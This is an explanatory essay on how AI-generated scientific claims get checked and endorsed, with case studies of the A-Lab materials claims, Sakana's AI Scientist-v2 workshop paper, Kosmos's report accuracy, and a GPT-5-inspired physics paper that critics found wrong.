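Lean's kernel can check whether a proof is valid because everything it needs is in the files. An empirical claim also depends on how the data were collected, whether the instrument measured the right thing, and whether the conclusion follows from the measurements, and any one of these can fail on its own. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a preprint by one of its own researchers, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's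 *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had referred to the study. Re-running the calculations would not have shown where the data came from. A human wrote that preprint, but an AI system can analyse unreliable data just as easily.

### What a repeat can show

People use words like "reproduced" and "replicated" for quite different amounts of work.

| What someone does | What it can expose | What it can miss |
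|---|---|---|
| Runs the original code on the original data | Reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | Mistakes in the code or the data |
| Analyses the original data afresh | Mistakes in the code, or a result that depends on one choice of method | Bad data, or a measurement that fits two explanations |
| Repeats the experiment | A fluke, a contaminated sample or invented data | A limitation of the instrument, if both experiments use the same kind |
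| Tests the claim with a different kind of measurement | An error that came from the original method | A wrong assumption behind both methods |

Re-running code may take minutes, and AI systems can do it themselves. Repeating an experiment can take months.

An expert who comments on a new finding has usually judged only whether the hypothesis is interesting, which roughly means worth testing. She can be right about that even if the hypothesis is false.

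### A measurement that fitted old and new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was an early example of the difference. Its robots mix powders, heat them and record how the product scatters X-rays. Software then decides whether the robots have made the intended compound. In November 2023 its developers published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in *Nature*, reporting that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

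Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected on X, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton joined him for a full reanalysis. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

Many of the errors were about how atoms are arranged in a crystal. If sodium chloride and potassium chloride crystallise together, the sodium and potassium atoms are spread at random over the same set of positions. The computer predictions behind the A-Lab's targets gave each element its own positions, in a regular order. An ordered version of a known disordered crystal could count as a new material, but only if its atoms are in order. X-rays may not show whether they are, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost equally. Leeman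 and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

They argue that anyone who claims a new material must also ask whether known ones would explain the pattern. A good match with the predicted compound does not verify the claim if a known compound would have matched equally well. Running the A-Lab's software again would have given the same match.

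Endorsements were mixed even among specialists. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach was "worthy of high-level publication", but that a knowledgeable human still had to work out what the laboratory had made. She knew that step, the weakest one, well, and she endorsed the method's promise without accepting the discoveries. *Nature*'s referees had recommended publication, or at least not prevented it, but readers cannot tell whether any of them specialised in this kind of X-ray analysis. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

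The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later explained in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. The two groups therefore still disagree about how many compounds the A-Lab identified correctly, but the developers no longer claim that the materials are novel, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

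### Test questions that were also in the training data

In machine learning, the experiment is a computer program, so repeating it should take relatively few resources. Referees who read only the paper can still miss a fault in the data.

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper produced entirely by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, had passed peer review. The system chose the hypothesis, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the company submitted three such papers, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

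One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance. It tested whether a penalty applied during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, using arithmetic expressions. The penalty didn't help, a result that suited the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which looks for informative failures.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the three reviews. One reviewer gave a confidence score of 4, meaning confident but not certain. The other gave a 2, which the review form defines as meaning that the reviewer quite likely did not understand "central parts of the paper". Both liked the topic and the explanation of why the idea had failed, and neither mentioned looking at the code.

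The developers checked and found that about 57% of the training and test data overlapped. This is a serious problem in a study of whether a network can handle new cases. Suppose a network has already seen 57% of the test questions and answers all of those correctly, but gets only 40% of the rest right without the penalty and 60% with it. Its overall scores are then about 74% and 83%, so an improvement of 20 percentage points on new questions looks like one of 9. A smaller improvement could easily be lost in random variation between runs, and a researcher would report that the idea had failed. The overlap does not prove that this happened, but it leaves the paper's conclusion uncertain.

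The more confident reviewer also recommended a study slightly different from the one the system had carried out. The reviewer described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the input so far. The developers point out that the penalty acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each symbol, and that the paper's wording could mislead readers on this point.

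Reviewers for a machine-learning workshop would probably have recognised the overlap if they had seen it. So the endorsers had roughly the right expertise but, as far as the published reviews show, had not used it on the weakest step. They judged the paper interesting enough for a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The verdict was reasonable, and the developers agreed with it, although they thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

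The success is also weak evidence of how often the system writes an acceptable paper. The developers picked three of the about 40 ideas it had produced, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They say they wanted to know whether it could get even one paper through review. They then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but they never carried out the final review that would have decided this.

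### When the analysis is right and the interpretation is not

A system can also analyse good data correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Edison Scientific announced Kosmos in November 2025. The system takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. On an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports. The scientists had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited for that statement. A false statement would often have failed this check.

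| Kind of statement | Share the scientists found accurate | Number of statements this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The paper's summary gives the overall figure, but the figure for interpretation matters more to someone who wants to vouch for a discovery, since a discovery is usually an interpretation. That figure is also the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed that it made claims that were too strong. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, so at the overall rate about five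 of them are likely to be wrong.

In one of the paper's seven discoveries, Kosmos concluded that a higher level of the protein SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. It used a method based on chance differences in inheritance. Some people inherit gene variants that raise the level of a protein, and if those people also tend to have healthier hearts, the protein may be the cause. Human researchers applied the same method to the same data. They and Kosmos each identified 32 proteins, 31 of them the same, and their estimates of SOD2's effect were close (−0.258 and −0.231).

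This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos did the analysis properly. It is much weaker evidence that SOD2 protects the heart, because both analyses are wrong if the gene variant affects the heart in some other way. Kosmos also proposed a mechanism: the variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches. However, current databases predict no such site at that position. Laboratory experiments to test the idea were still under way when the paper appeared.

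Another of the discoveries, about why certain neurons in the ageing mouse brain are vulnerable, has better support. Collaborators found the same pattern in another research group's data, although the changes were smaller, and a similar trend in human patients. This is closer to repeating the experiment, but it still doesn't establish that the proposed cause is correct.

The most prominent endorsements came from the academic groups that had supplied the data. They estimated that a full Kosmos run had done work that would have taken them about six months. They were specialists in the weakest step, because they knew what the data could support, but several had also co-written the Kosmos paper. Their estimate covers only the labour Kosmos saved, since someone could spend six months on an analysis and still reach a false conclusion.

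*When AI Does Science* (2025) reports a separate test of three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology. It compared the genes Kosmos had picked with genes chosen at random, because a group of genes that seems to predict an outcome may do no better than many other groups. The results were mixed. The gene CDO1 held up, while a set of 12 genes had a modest effect that fell short of the threshold for a discovery. An expert who had read only Kosmos's explanations could not have known which hypotheses would hold up.

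### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

Theoretical physicists often have no experiment to settle an argument, and they rarely write their derivations in a formal language like Lean, so they depend on colleagues to read the argument closely.

In late 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu 2025) examines whether certain changes to quantum mechanics can be compatible with relativity. In the nonlinear versions that Hsu considers, the rule for how a system evolves depends on the state the system is in, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics.

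According to relativity, observers can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Physicists can therefore slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on the choice. The Tomonaga-Schwinger equation describes how the quantum state changes when a small part of a slice moves forward in time. If two places are too far apart for light to travel between them, moving the slice forward at one and then the other must give the same state in either order. GPT-5 suggested using this requirement to test nonlinear theories, and Hsu concluded that they generally fail it.

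*Physics Letters B* published the paper after peer review. Greg Brockman and Mark Chen of OpenAI, who are not specialists in quantum field theory, promoted it as evidence that AI can contribute original ideas to physics. They were vouching for its novelty and for the promise of their own company's model.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first judged the paper on plausibility. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post in his newsletter superposer, he called the paper unnecessary because physicists had answered the question 35 years earlier, but wrote that he had no reason to believe it was wrong. He then looked more closely and updated the post to say that the paper was wrong.

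Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that GPT-5's test detects the wrong property. The known objection to nonlinear theories, which Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski found around 1990, involves two people, Alice and Bob, who share a pair of entangled particles. Suppose that the way Bob's particle evolves depends on its own average spin, which starts at 0. When Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's points down, and its average spin becomes −1. His particle immediately starts to evolve differently, however far away it is, so Alice could use her measurement to signal faster than light. GPT-5's test includes neither entanglement nor measurement. According to Oppenheim, it accepts theories in which each point is affected only by what is at that point, and rejects all others, whether or not they are nonlinear.

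Hsu had partly anticipated this. He found that the simplest local theory passes the test if measurements at distant places do not interfere with each other, but argued that nonlinear evolution would make them interfere over time. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, replies that they still do not interfere if the equation is set up in the standard way, so that the fields evolve by the ordinary linear rules and the nonlinear term acts only on the state. Diósi also notes that Hsu drew support from his own earlier work, in which the nonlinear term connected distant places from the start.

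The two critics agree that Hsu's argument fails, but they disagree about his conclusion. Oppenheim believes that the local nonlinear theory conflicts with relativity, for the reason Gisin and Polchinski gave. Diósi accepts that the theory would allow signals faster than light, but says that its equation still has the form relativity requires. In a comment on Oppenheim's post, Hsu suggested that his new conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, and pointed out that physicists are still proposing such theories. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) said the argument that nonlinear theories typically fail the test had been rebutted.

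Unlike Brockman and Chen, Hsu was qualified to find the error. He had already published on nonlinear quantum mechanics, and he states in the paper that he checked the whole of it. He also used several AI models to check one another's work, a method he describes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. The reasoning, as Kajuri explains in *AI's First Physics Paper*, is that an idea is probably good if one model proposes it, another criticises it and they end up agreeing.

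That depends on whether the models tend to miss the same things. Oppenheim asked three leading models of the time to review the paper, and none found the error until he pointed them to it. GPT-5.1's reply then described his challenge as "exactly the right one". Newer models may do better, but this case resembles Barnett's chickens, where more agreeing opinions add nothing if they all come from the same method.

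Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, had a more encouraging experience when he supervised Claude through more than 110 drafts on a project in his own field. In *Vibe physics*, he reports that the model could do frontier science with his guidance, but was sloppy enough that he found expertise in the subject essential for judging its accuracy.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned about such cases before most of these systems existed. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that scientists like AI tools because they expect the tools to make them more productive and objective, and so to make up for human shortcomings. But people have limited insight into how well they understand something, so a tool that supplies a ready explanation can leave them believing they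 understand more about the world than they do.

Kosmos's account of SOD2 connects a gene variant, a small RNA molecule, a protein and a scarred heart in one story. A reader who can follow the story could easily feel that she knows why it is true, but she has learned only what would explain the data if every link were real.

Messeri and Crockett also worry about science as a whole. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a summary from Yale University, Crockett says that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science. Scientists who all use similar tools may ask similar questions and overlook the same errors, as the three models did with Hsu's paper.

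Others expect AI to broaden science. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences points out that hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, but an AI system can draw on both and find connections that no specialist would. The unit distance proof supports this, since the model connected geometry with a part of number theory that few geometers knew.

Both views can be right. An AI system may find more connections between fields than people do, but people from both fields still need to check each connection. Mathematicians from both sides could check the unit distance proof within days because the whole argument was written out. Geneticists and cardiologists might need years to check a claimed link between a gene and a heart disease. Messeri and Crockett's warning applies most strongly in the meantime, when people have an explanation but have not yet tested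 it.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

That period will get longer if AI systems propose hypotheses faster than people can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), for which the company interviewed ten of its own researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. It says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

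Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, write that scientists who know the field well need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries in its reports, and that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

In medicine, AI can propose a treatment much faster than people can test it. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that proposed a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, an age-related eye disease that often leads to blindness. Robin did in hours what would typically take a research team weeks or months, but a candidate treatment still has to go through trials in patients, which take years.

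When a laboratory cannot test everything, an expert's opinion about which ideas are promising becomes more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system produces 40 hypotheses, of which four are true, and that a laboratory can afford to test ten. If it picks ten at random, it will find one true hypothesis on average. If an expert calls 70% of the true hypotheses and 20% of the false ones promising, she will pick out about ten, of which 2.8 will be true on average, so the laboratory will make nearly three times as many discoveries for the same money by testing her picks.

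But about 72% of the hypotheses she called promising are false. Her opinion is a good reason to test a hypothesis, but not to believe it before the experiment is done. A newspaper that reports one of the ten under the headline "Expert hails AI discovery" will probably be reporting something false, even though she did her job well.
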